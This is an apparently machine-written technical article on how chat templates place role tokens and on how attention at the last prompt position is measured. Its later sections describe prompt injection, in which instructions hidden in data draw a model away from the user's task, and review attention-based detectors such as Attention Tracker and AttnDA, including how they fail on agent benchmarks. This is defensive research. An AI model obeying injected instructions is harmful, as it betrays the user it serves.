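# Attention to the first role token in chat models, and what it says about the model's focus at its first reply token

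## How a chat prompt is laid out and where the first reply token is computed

A chat model is a language model trained further to answer messages. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation and special markers) and produces one more. Attention moves information between positions in that sequence. A model has many attention heads, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can attend to. In many chat models, a large number of heads give most of that weight to the first token of the prompt. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives attention from many positions regardless of the text's content. In some models, the first token also happens to be a role token, which is part of the formatting that marks who is speaking.

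It is disputed whether this concentration of attention shows what a model is focused on when it begins its reply. To ask the question precisely, we need to know which token comes first in the prompt and at which position the model computes the first token of its reply. Outsiders can read attention weights only in open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, so the findings may not hold for closed models.

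### From a list of messages to one sequence

An application that uses a chat model keeps the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has text and a role, which is "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages, or "assistant" for the model's replies. A chat template is the fixed format that turns this list into one token sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose site hosts many open-weight models, stresses that a chat is still just a sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Formats can differ even when two models share a base model, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do. Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps each user message in a pair of instruction tags, while Zephyr-7B puts a tag with the speaker's role before every message.

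Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, uses a format with the name ChatML. As Qwen's *Key Concepts* lays it out, a message opens with a marker, im_start, followed by the role, a line break and the text, and closes with a second marker, im_end. Take the system message "You are a cat." and the question "How are you?". In Qwen's format they make 22 tokens, at positions 0 to 21:

| Position | Token | Function |
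|---|---|---|
| 0 | im_start | opens the first message |
| 1 | "system" | names the role |
| 2 | line break | ends the header |
| 3–7 | "You", "are", "a", "cat", full stop | system message |
| 8 | im_end | closes the message |
| 9 | line break | separates messages |
| 10 | im_start | opens the second message |
| 11 | "user" | names the role |
| 12 | line break | ends the header |
| 13–16 | "How", "are", "you", question mark | user's question |
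| 17 | im_end | closes the message |
| 18 | line break | separates messages |
| 19 | im_start | opens the reply |
| 20 | "assistant" | names the role |
| 21 | line break | last prompt position |

A contributor's post on Hugging Face gives the token IDs for the same question in Qwen3-8B. "How are you?" is four tokens (4340, 525, 498, 30), and the header that opens a reply is three (151644, 77091, 198).

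The template, rather than a person, adds the header at positions 19 to 21 so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Hugging Face warns that without this header, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

### The marker and the word

People use "role token" to mean either the im_start marker or the word that names the role. In the example, the marker is at position 0 and the role word, "system", is at position 1.

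Qwen classes the marker as a control token, which represents a function instead of a piece of text. Its number, 151644, is just past the 151,643 tokens that Qwen's tokenizer (the program that splits text) learned from ordinary writing. The role word is one of those ordinary tokens. The word "user" is number 872 in a header and 1196 in the phrase "Hello user" from the Hugging Face post, but only because the tokenizer includes the preceding space in the token. Likewise, "assistant" is 77091 in a header and 17847 after "Hello".

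This difference affects what attention to position 0 could mean. In Qwen, the same token opens system, user and assistant messages, so it doesn't identify the speaker. A head that attends to position 0 is attending to a generic start-of-message marker, and the word that names the role comes at position 1.

The role word at position 1 can change without the user doing anything. The Qwen2.5 template added a default system message ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.") when the application sent none. Qwen3 dropped this default, according to *核心概念* ("core concepts") in the Chinese edition of Qwen's documentation. If the application sends only a user's question, position 1 is therefore "system" in Qwen2.5 and "user" in Qwen3, with im_start at position 0 in both.

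The first role token, strictly, is the earliest token of either kind. In Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma that is always the marker.

### Three formats compared

Many models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, begin the prompt with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which does not mark a role. The first role token is therefore not always the first token in the prompt.

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 and earlier |
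|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | im_start marker | BOS token | BOS token |
| First role marker | position 0 | position 1 | position 1 |
| First role word | position 1 | position 2 | position 2 |
| Role that can come first | system or user | system or user | user only |
| Reply header | marker, "assistant", line break | marker, "assistant", closing marker, two line breaks | marker, "model", line break |

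The tokenizer configurations, the files that specify how software builds the sequence, match this. A user's copy of the Qwen3.5-9B configuration on Hugging Face leaves the BOS entry empty and switches off the option to add one. The separate model configuration of Qwen3-8B, also on Hugging Face, does list a BOS number, 151643, but the tokenizer does not insert it, so the sequence in the contributor's post begins with 151644. Qwen also advises against setting im_start as the BOS token, because the first message might then open with two of them during fine-tuning.

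For Llama 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows the BOS token first, then the role word between two header markers. A copy of the configuration on Hugging Face adds the BOS token only to the first message. The Llama 3.1 template in *Chat templates*, a guide from the AI hardware company SambaNova, also starts with the BOS token. For Llama 4, Meta renamed the header markers but kept the BOS token at the start.

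Of the three, Gemma is the easiest to miscount. The template in a copy of the first Gemma configuration on Hugging Face puts the BOS token before the start-of-turn marker. The sample dialogues in Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* begin with the marker itself, so counting from them would wrongly put the first role token at position 0. The template also raises an error if the first message has the system role, because these models support only "user" and "model". Google tells developers to put standing instructions inside the first user message instead. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces a new turn marker and a system role, but the BOS token still comes first in a copy of the Gemma 4 configuration on Hugging Face.

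All of this assumes that the researcher's code builds the prompt correctly. The tokenizer in Google's Gemma library adds the BOS token only on request, so leaving out that option moves the role marker to position 0. Hugging Face cautions that some tokenizers add a second BOS token if a program formats the chat as text first and then tokenizes it with default settings. In Llama 3, this would push the first role marker to position 2. If the prompt was built correctly, a study that reports attention to "the first token" of a Llama or Gemma prompt has measured attention to the BOS token.

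### How attention divides its weight

All these models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B), and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information across positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. The vector at a position begins as a representation of one token and gradually gains information from its context.

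An attention head does its part in three steps.

1. It multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. Values hold the content that the head can pass on.
2. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each available position by taking their dot product, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. This is the score.
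3. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions.

In symbols, let $q_i$ be the query at position $i$, $k_j$ the key and $v_j$ the value at position $j$, and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the output $z_i$ of the head, are

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=0}^{i}\exp(s_{im})},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j=0}^{i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

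The first expression is the softmax function. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights of one head at one position add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension $d$ of the vectors. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely changes anything.

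The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask gives zero weight to every later position. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. Position 21 in the cat example divides its weight among 22 positions, and an even split would give each about 0.045.

Attention is rarely split evenly, because the exponential magnifies differences in score. Suppose position 0 scores 5 points above the other 21 positions, which all tie. Its weight is then $e^5/(e^5+21)$, or about 0.88. With the same lead in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, its weight would be about 0.13, because the denominator would include 999 other positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) identifies this growing denominator as one way absolute position affects attention weights, even in models whose scores are designed to depend only on the distance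 between tokens. The first token needs a very large lead to keep a weight near 1 in a long prompt.

Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel and then joins their outputs. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, according to its configuration on Hugging Face. Groups of four heads share keys and values to save memory, but each head forms its own queries and therefore has its own attention weights.

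### The last prompt position

The model passes all positions in a prompt through its layers in parallel. Each position ends with a final vector, which an output layer can turn into a probability for every token in the vocabulary that it comes next. Training uses the predictions at all positions, but when the model answers a user, only the prediction at the last prompt position matters, because the prompt already contains the token that follows each earlier position.

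In the cat example, the model computes the first reply token at position 21, which holds a line break. The software picks a token from the resulting probabilities and appends it as position 22. Position 22 then has its own query, and its attention feeds into the *second* reply token. "The attention of the first reply token" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the attention at position 21 or at position 22. The attention weights that feed into the choice of the first reply token are those at position 21, the last prompt position.

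Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, collected attention weights at the corresponding position, the last token of the input. But their prompts already contained the start of an answer, so that token was not a template token. They also excluded template tokens from their totals and rescaled the rest, so they report shares for user, assistant and BOS tokens but not for the first role token.

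Reasoning models' templates can extend the reply header. When thinking is off, Qwen3's template adds an empty thinking block after the header, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes. In the token numbers from the contributor's post, this block takes four tokens, which would move the last prompt position in the example from 21 to 25. When thinking is on, Qwen3's prompt ends at the plain header, and the first reply token is normally the tag that opens the thinking block, which hardly depends on the question. The Qwen3.5 template puts that tag and a line break in the prompt, so the first reply token is the first token of the reasoning. Comparing attention "at the first reply token" across these cases therefore means comparing quite different predictions.

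The quantity of interest is the attention weight $a_{n-1,\,r}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $r$ is the position of its first role token. Each head in each layer has one such weight, so Qwen3-8B gives 36 × 32 = 1,152 of them for a single prompt. In the cat example the weight is $a_{21,0}$. In Llama 3 or Gemma it is $a_{n-1,1}$, and $a_{n-1,0}$ is the weight on the BOS token. Raschka notes that some newer architectures replace many of their attention layers with other mechanisms, so they give fewer weights. In a layer with sliding-window attention, which reaches back only a limited distance, the weight is zero once the prompt is long enough that the first role token falls outside the window.

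Someone might read a large attention weight as focus because the weights are shares of a fixed total, computed where the model predicts its first reply token. Wang and colleagues treat the share on user tokens as a proxy for how much a model relies on what the user supplied. Others dispute reading weights as focus because a weight measures only how much of one value vector one head mixed in. That vector may be tiny, or, as Raschka points out, other heads and later layers may change or redirect its contribution.

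## How concentration on the first role token is measured

The claim that a model attends "mostly" to the first role token reduces many attention weights to one number. In Qwen3-8B, there are 1,152 of these weights for a single prompt. There are several ways to combine them, and the choice can change which part of the prompt ranks highest.

Four made-up heads are enough to show the disagreement. At the last prompt position, they divide their weight like this:

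| Head | First role token | User's question | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.475 | 0.388 | 0.138 |

Two heads attend almost entirely to the role token, and two attend mostly to the question. The role token receives the most attention when averaged across heads, but no individual head resembles that average.

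### Measures at the last prompt position

The simplest measure is the raw attention weight from the last prompt position to the first role token, $a^{(\ell,h)}_{n-1,r}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. It is exact for one head and one token, but it doesn't capture how the head divides the rest of its weight or the length of the value vector that the weight multiplies.

A question usually spans several tokens, so researchers add up the weights over a group $G$ of tokens. Often they then average over all $L$ layers and the $H$ heads in each:

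$$A_G=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\sum_{j\in G}a^{(\ell,h)}_{n-1,j}.$$

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this form in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* for models that drive cars and control robots. They divided the tokens into image tokens, prompt tokens and previously generated tokens. Every token belongs to a group, so any weight that an attention sink in the prompt absorbs counts as attention to the prompt. They treat the attention shares as descriptive only, and measure influence on the decision separately by altering the inputs.

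Groups also differ in length. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens in the group gives the mean per token, $A_G/|G|$. If the question in the four-head example has four tokens, like "How are you?", each gets 0.097 on average, about a fifth of what the role token gets. But a long message can have a very low mean and still receive more weight in total than the role token.

Measuring total attention can give a different ratio from measuring attention per token. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined an image generator that reads its text prompt inside a chat template. Five template tokens received 19% of the attention from image positions, and the prompt's content received 4.6%. The template tokens therefore received about four times as much attention as the content in total, but 6.4 times as much per token.

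*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) applies both measures to a chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as it replies to emotional messages. It sums weights to compare parts of the prompt (the BOS token alone received 34.8%) and uses means per token to compare emotional words with other words in the same message. But its template group combines the role tokens with the text of the system instructions, and it averages over every step of the reply, so it gives no separate figure for the first role token or the first reply token.

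A third option is to ask which single token gets the most weight:

$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{j}\,a^{(\ell,h)}_{n-1,j}.$$

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses this maximum to trace which earlier tokens contributed to a generated one, and takes the weights from the position that computed the token. The measure ignores how far the largest weight is above the next, so a token with 0.34 against 0.33 counts the same as one with 0.98. In the four-head example, the role token has the largest weight in heads 1 and 2. If heads 3 and 4 spread their remaining weight fairly evenly, each question token gets about 0.18 and one of them has the largest weight in each head, so the role token and the question tie at two heads each. If the researcher averages the heads before looking for the largest weight, the role token has it and there is no tie.

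*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports two of these measures for GPT2-Medium on ordinary web text. The first token received the most attention in 76% of pairs of a head and a query position, but it received only 52% of the attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure for Llama and other widely used models, in which the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

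No published study appears to report which token receives the most attention at the last prompt position of a chat model. The 76% figure for GPT2-Medium covers every query position, and GPT2-Medium is not a chat model. Wang and colleagues come closest, but the shares they report don't cover the role tokens. The claim that a chat model attends most to the first role token when it produces its first reply token is therefore still an extrapolation from related measurements, though it would take little work to check.

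Entropy measures how spread out a head's attention is, without reference to any particular token:

$$E=-\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}a_{n-1,j}\log a_{n-1,j}.$$

Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\log n$ when all $n$ tokens get the same amount. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides entropy by $\log n$ so that longer contexts don't automatically score higher. Suppose that on the 22-token cat prompt, head 1 puts 0.90 of its attention on the role token and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 21 tokens. Its entropy is 0.63 out of a possible 3.09, or 0.20 after the division. The result would be the same if the 0.90 went to the question mark instead of the role token.

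Entropy is low when attention concentrates on any token, so *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) plots it alongside measures specific to one position. *Integral Transformer* (2025) computes entropy for each head, and only at the last token, because that token can attend to the most others. Li and colleagues average the heads in a layer before computing entropy, which can hide concentration. For example, two heads that each put all their weight on a different token have zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. Li and colleagues also found that attention entropy correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the model's uncertainty about the next token, so a head's narrow attention is poor evidence that the model's uncertainty about its reply is low.

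### Sink score and sink rate

Many published figures on first-token concentration use two measures from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The sink score is the average weight that a token receives in one head. The sink rate is the share of heads whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. With positions counted from 0,

$$\alpha_r^{(\ell,h)}=\frac{1}{n-r}\sum_{i=r}^{n-1}a^{(\ell,h)}_{i,r},\qquad \mathrm{Sink}_r^{\epsilon}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\alpha_r^{(\ell,h)}>\epsilon\right],$$

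where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

**The sink score averages over all query positions, including but not limited to the last prompt position.** In a 22-token prompt, a head could give position 0 a weight of 0.95 from positions 1 to 20 and 0 from position 21, where the first reply token is predicted. Its sink score would still be 0.91, counting position 0's weight of 1 on itself. Another head could give position 0 a weight of 1 from position 21 and 0 from positions 1 to 20. Its sink score would be only 0.09, so it wouldn't count as a sink head. A claim about the first reply token therefore needs $a_{n-1,r}$, which can't be inferred from a high sink score or sink rate.

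In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) say they extracted attention weights "during the initial decoding step". This sounds like a measurement at the first reply token, but their formula averages over every position in the sequence. They call the result a BOS sink score and apply it to Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. Qwen's tokenizer adds no BOS token, so unless their code inserted one, the Qwen3 score measures attention to whatever token was at position 0.

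The sink rate loses even more information, because with a threshold of 0.3 it counts a head with a score of 0.31 the same as one with 0.99. If the four made-up heads gave the role token the same weights from every position, heads 1 and 2 would pass this threshold and the sink rate would be 50%. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict and depended less on text length than higher thresholds did. They say there is no principled way to find the best value, and they recommend comparing models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. The measure doesn't work for very short prompts. Position 0 gives itself a weight of 1, so its score in a three-token prompt is at least 0.33, and every head counts as a "sink head".

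By this measure, chat training changes little. Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 98.85% for the chat version of Llama-3-8B and 99.02% for the base model. The gap was larger for Mistral-7B, at 88.34% for the chat version and 97.49% for the base model. These figures show that strong attention to the first token is widespread among the heads of chat models, but they don't measure how much of it remains at the last prompt position.

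Other definitions are much stricter. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), which studied small two-layer transformers, requires a sink head to give the first token more than 90% of its weight at positions where the text is random. None of the four made-up heads meets that cutoff, since head 1 has exactly 0.90. Su and colleagues describe a criterion that adds up the attention a token receives from all positions and compares the total with the average over tokens, with a cutoff as high as 1,000 times that average. The weights at each position sum to 1, so in a prompt of $n$ tokens the average total is 1 and no token can receive more than $n$. A prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore couldn't contain a sink under that cutoff.

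Within a moderate range, the threshold often makes little difference, but this depends on the model. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeated its main comparisons with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 and found the same trends. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) measured the depth at which a sink first appears, using 24 combinations of thresholds and query windows. The median depth was 4 for Qwen2.5 and 7 for Qwen3 in every combination, but for GLM-Z1 it ranged from 6 to 11.

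### Weighting by value norm

All the measures so far use only attention weights, but a head passes on each weight multiplied by a value vector. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. Let $x_j$ be the input to the attention layer at position $j$, and let $f(x_j)$ be its value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the model's full width. The contribution of position $j$ is then

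$$c_j=\left\lVert a_{n-1,j}\,f(x_j)\right\rVert=a_{n-1,j}\left\lVert f(x_j)\right\rVert .$$

They tested this on BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The lengths $\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$ varied widely, from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head. For the separator token, a formatting token that receives very large weights in BERT, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. In a German-to-English translation model, they also matched source and target words more accurately using weighted lengths than using weights alone. This result is reassuring because the correct matches don't depend on any theory of attention.

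If the role token's value norm in the four-head example were a tenth of every other token's, its mean contribution would fall from 0.475 to 0.048, while the question's would stay at 0.388, about eight times as large. A smaller norm is realistic for first tokens, since Gu and colleagues found much smaller value norms at the first token of Llama-3-8B than elsewhere. The factor of ten is only for illustration, and a researcher would have to measure the real one for each head.

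Norms measure a vector's length but not its direction. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel when the head adds them, so the sum of $c_j$ over the tokens of a question is an upper limit on the length of their joint contribution. A short vector can also matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The result also depends on which vector the researcher measures. Kobayashi and colleagues include the output matrix, but Gu and colleagues report the length of the value vector before it. These lengths can differ because the matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others.

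### Dropping the role token and rescaling

A simpler correction is to delete the sink from the data. The researcher removes the weight on the first role token and divides each remaining weight by what is left:

$$\tilde a_{j}=\frac{a_{n-1,j}}{1-a_{n-1,r}}\qquad (j\neq r).$$

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how vision-language models refer to objects in a scene, excludes the BOS token and calls this common practice. Wang and colleagues excluded the template tokens but kept the BOS token, so their totals could still include an attention sink.

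In the four-head example, the question's mean share rises to 0.388/0.525, or 0.738, if the researcher averages over heads first and then rescales. Rescaling each head separately gives the question shares of 0.50, 0.33, 0.78 and 0.79, with a mean of 0.600. Researchers should report which order they used.

The difference comes from heads 1 and 2, which left only 0.10 and 0.15 of their weight for anything but the role token. Averaging first lets these two heads count for little, while rescaling each head separately counts all four equally. In head 1, it turns a weight of 0.05 on the question into 0.50. To see whether this is fair, write the head's output as

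$$z=a_r v_r+(1-a_r)\,\bar v,$$

where $a_r$ and $v_r$ are the weight and value of the role token, and $\bar v$ is the rescaled average of all the other values. If $v_r$ is close to zero, head 1 really outputs about a tenth of $\bar v$. Rescaling treats it as if it had output the whole of $\bar v$, and so gives a nearly silent head the same say as head 4. Weighting by value norm doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it when the values are available.

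If $v_r$ is not close to zero, rescaling removes a contribution that the model used. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) tested this in models that control robots. It compared masking the BOS token, which scales up the other weights so that they sum to one, with setting the BOS token's value to zero and leaving the weights alone. On average, the increase in the other weights fell far short of replacing the lost BOS contribution, and masking changed the layer's output more than zeroing did. The analysis excluded positions where any head gave the BOS token more than 99.99% of its weight, because dividing by nearly zero is unstable. This removed only 2.8% of positions overall, but about half of those in layer 1, where attention to the BOS token was strongest.

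### Choosing heads and layers

Here is how the four-head example comes out under the different measures:

| Measure at the last prompt position | First role token | User's question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over heads | 0.475 | 0.388 |
| Mean over heads, per token (four-token question) | 0.475 | 0.097 |
| Largest weight in any head | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Head that attends most to the question | 0.05 | 0.75 |
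| Role token dropped, rescaled after averaging | – | 0.738 |
| Role token dropped, rescaled in each head | – | 0.600 |
| Weighted by value norm (a tenth for the role token) | 0.048 | 0.388 |

Unlike a mean, a maximum over heads shows only whether some head attends strongly to a token. In a model with 1,152 heads, several tokens will often each have such a head. Wang and colleagues took, from one middle layer, the head that gave the most weight to user tokens. This was sensible because heads do different jobs, and an average can hide the few that retrieve information from the context. But that head can't show what the model as a whole attends to, because they chose it for its attention to the user's text. They also chose it on prompts without a chat template, so if it gives user tokens a smaller share of its attention once the template is present, some of the fall may come from the way they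 chose it.

Measured concentration also depends on the layer. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) averaged sink scores over the heads in each layer and found that the BOS token's score dips in the middle of the network and rises again. Sok and colleagues found high scores concentrated in the deeper layers, although Llama-3.1-8B also had high scores in early layers. A measurement from a middle layer may therefore show much weaker concentration than an average over all layers, even if both are correct. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to decide which words of a response matter most in training, averages over the heads of one fixed layer. Li and colleagues do the same by default, but they repeated their main experiment with a shallow and a deep layer.

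Reporting the full distribution of $a_{n-1,r}$ over heads and layers is safest. A histogram of the four-head example would show two clusters, near 0.05–0.10 and 0.85–0.90, so readers could distinguish it from a model in which every head gives the role token about half of its weight.

### Getting the weights out of the software

Many fast implementations of attention never store the weights. *Attention backends*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers library, explains that basic attention writes the full matrix of weights to memory, while optimized versions rearrange the computation to reduce memory traffic. The library's default is SDPA, an optimized version, and the basic version is called "eager". In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a Hugging Face forum post, a user of the speech model Whisper reports that its code rejects requests for attention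 weights under both SDPA and FlashAttention, another fast version. A researcher who wants the weights should load the model with the eager version.

Software can also return wrong weights. In another forum post, *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a user ran the chat version of Llama-2-7B on "Cats chase dogs" and printed the first head's matrix. Position 0 had a weight of 0.35 on itself and the rest on later positions, which a causal mask should prevent. A code change in the library, listed on SemanticDiff as *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, fixed a bug that could produce this pattern, and also covered Gemma and several other models. Hugging Face warns that the library can still silently drop the mask if a researcher plugs in a custom attention function, perhaps to record the weights, without registering a matching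 mask function.

Two checks catch such errors. Position 0 must give itself a weight of exactly 1, and every position must give a weight of 0 to the positions after it.

At the first generation step, the library returns a square matrix for each head, with one row per prompt position. The last row holds the weights at the last prompt position, while averaging over all the rows gives something close to a sink score. For Qwen3-8B and a 1,000-token prompt, the full matrices contain about 1.15 billion weights, and the last rows contain 1.15 million of them. The library can switch attention implementations while a model is loaded, so a researcher can run all but the final prompt token with a fast implementation, keep the stored keys and values, and then run the final token with the eager one. This returns only the rows for the position that produces the first reply token.

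## The view that attention weights show what the model is using

In the cat example, the last prompt position holds a line break. Its starting vector is the same whether the user asks "How are you?" or asks for a recipe. By the last layer, that vector has to favor a sensible first word for the reply, and any information about the question has to reach it through attention. The feed-forward networks work on one position at a time, so a standard transformer has no other way to move information between positions. If a head gives a position zero weight, the head takes nothing from that position. This reliance on attention is the main reason to think that attention weights show what a model is using.

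Information can travel between positions in steps. If position 20 collected the relevant information from the question in an earlier layer, position 21 can get it by attending to position 20 instead of the question. Attending to one token may therefore bring in content from another, and the weights in a single layer show only the latest step.

Research on reducing models' memory use supports the view. A model normally stores the keys and values of every prompt position while it writes its reply. *SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used attention from the end of the prompt to decide which positions each head should keep. In a test on a model that can read a million tokens, the attention of the last 16 tokens determined which 1,024 or so positions each head kept from prompts of up to 380,000 tokens. The model still found a sentence hidden in the text, with only a small loss of accuracy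 beyond 140,000 tokens. In another model, the important positions changed when the researchers asked a different question about the same document.

The result shows that the positions with high weights include what the model needs, because discarding more than 99% of the positions should have ruined the answers if attention had little to do with use. But the single highest weight could still be on something the model doesn't need. The method doesn't exclude the first token, and an attention sink there can take one of a head's thousand places and leave the rest for content.

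### Detecting distraction at the last prompt position

The best-known attempt to read focus at the last prompt position comes from security research. In a prompt injection, text the model should treat as data, such as an email to summarize, contains an instruction that the model may follow instead of the user's. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that some heads in Llama-3-8B attend strongly to the original instruction when the data is harmless, and much less when it contains a competing instruction. The drop was larger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

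To find these heads, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 harmless sentences and made a second version of each with a simple competing instruction added. For each head, they summed the weight from the last prompt position to the original instruction. They then took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this sum over the normal sentences ($N$) and the attack sentences ($A$), and kept the head if

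$$\mu_N-k\,\sigma_N>\mu_A+k\,\sigma_A ,$$

with $k=4$ by default. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its weight on normal sentences and 0.10 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. It passes, because 0.40 is more than 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.07 it fails (0.32 against 0.38), even though the means are the same. The focus score of a new prompt is the average weight on the instruction over the heads that passed, and a low score signals an attack.

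Hung and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, deepset. Prompt-Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to detect such attacks, scored 0.97 on the first and 0.75 on deepset.

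These scores depend heavily on choosing the right heads. For Llama-3-8B on deepset:

| Heads used | AUROC | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.821 | 100% |
| $k=1$ | 0.825 | 42.8% |
| $k=2$ | 0.906 | 10.4% |
| $k=3$ | 0.985 | 2.1% |
| $k=4$ | 0.986 | 0.3% |
| $k=5$ | 0.869 | 0.1% |

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the best result comes from about three of them. In the published formula, attention to the first token and the template tokens counts toward each head's total of 1 but not toward the focus score. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token therefore adds close to zero to the score for both harmless prompts and attacks.

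It is less clear that the score measures focus on a task. The deepset prompts have no separate instruction, so the researchers added one ("Say xxxxxx"). They also tried other strings with a small Qwen2 model and got an AUROC of 0.965 with "today is tuesday" and 0.967 with "asfdsasd". Neither string gives the model a task to be distracted from. A simpler explanation is that a competing instruction attracts weight in these heads. Because each head's weights sum to 1, the other text in the prompt then gets less, regardless of its content.

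### What failed to transfer to agents

Hung and colleagues found that the same heads worked across their datasets. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this on agents, which call tools and read the results. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data.

They first had to fix a bug. The original code added a second BOS token to prompts that already had one, the error that Hugging Face warns about. This moved every later token by one position, so the code summed attention over slightly wrong spans. They also found that the code doesn't follow the published formula. For each head it computes

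$$\frac{A(\text{instruction})}{A(\text{instruction})+A(\text{data})},$$

where $A$ is the total weight on a span. This drops the first token and the template tokens altogether and rescales what is left. A head that gives 0.03 to the instruction and 0.01 to the data scores 0.75, the same as a head that gives them 0.60 and 0.20.

With the bug fixed, the method still averaged 0.97 on deepset but did much worse on some of the agent benchmarks. The table shows average AUROC over five models. AttnDA, Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, uses every head and weights each one by how far and how consistently its score shifts under attack, in either direction.

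| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, heads from synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, heads from the same benchmark | AttnDA, trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (email assistant) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (banking and Slack tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Choosing new heads solved most of the problem on InjecAgent but barely helped on AgentDojo. The analysis of Qwen2-1.5B suggests this is because Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls under attack. On AgentDojo, focus rose in 41.7% of heads, and the method discards all of those. AttnDA can use them, but its weights didn't transfer either. Versions trained on the other benchmarks scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. The weights it learned on AgentDojo had a cosine similarity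 of 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned elsewhere, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

Neither the useful heads nor the direction of the change carried over to these agent tasks. The exact percentages are uncertain because the AgentDojo sample had only 51 prompts, and about a quarter of the heads didn't keep a stable direction when the researchers resampled the data. Even so, the failure with the original heads seriously undermines the claim that the focus score is a general measure of what a model is focused on.

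### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Detecting an attack is different from detecting that the model will follow it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, distinguished the two in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model, recorded whether the model obeyed, and compared both the attacks it obeyed and those it didn't with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The selection rule kept 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.

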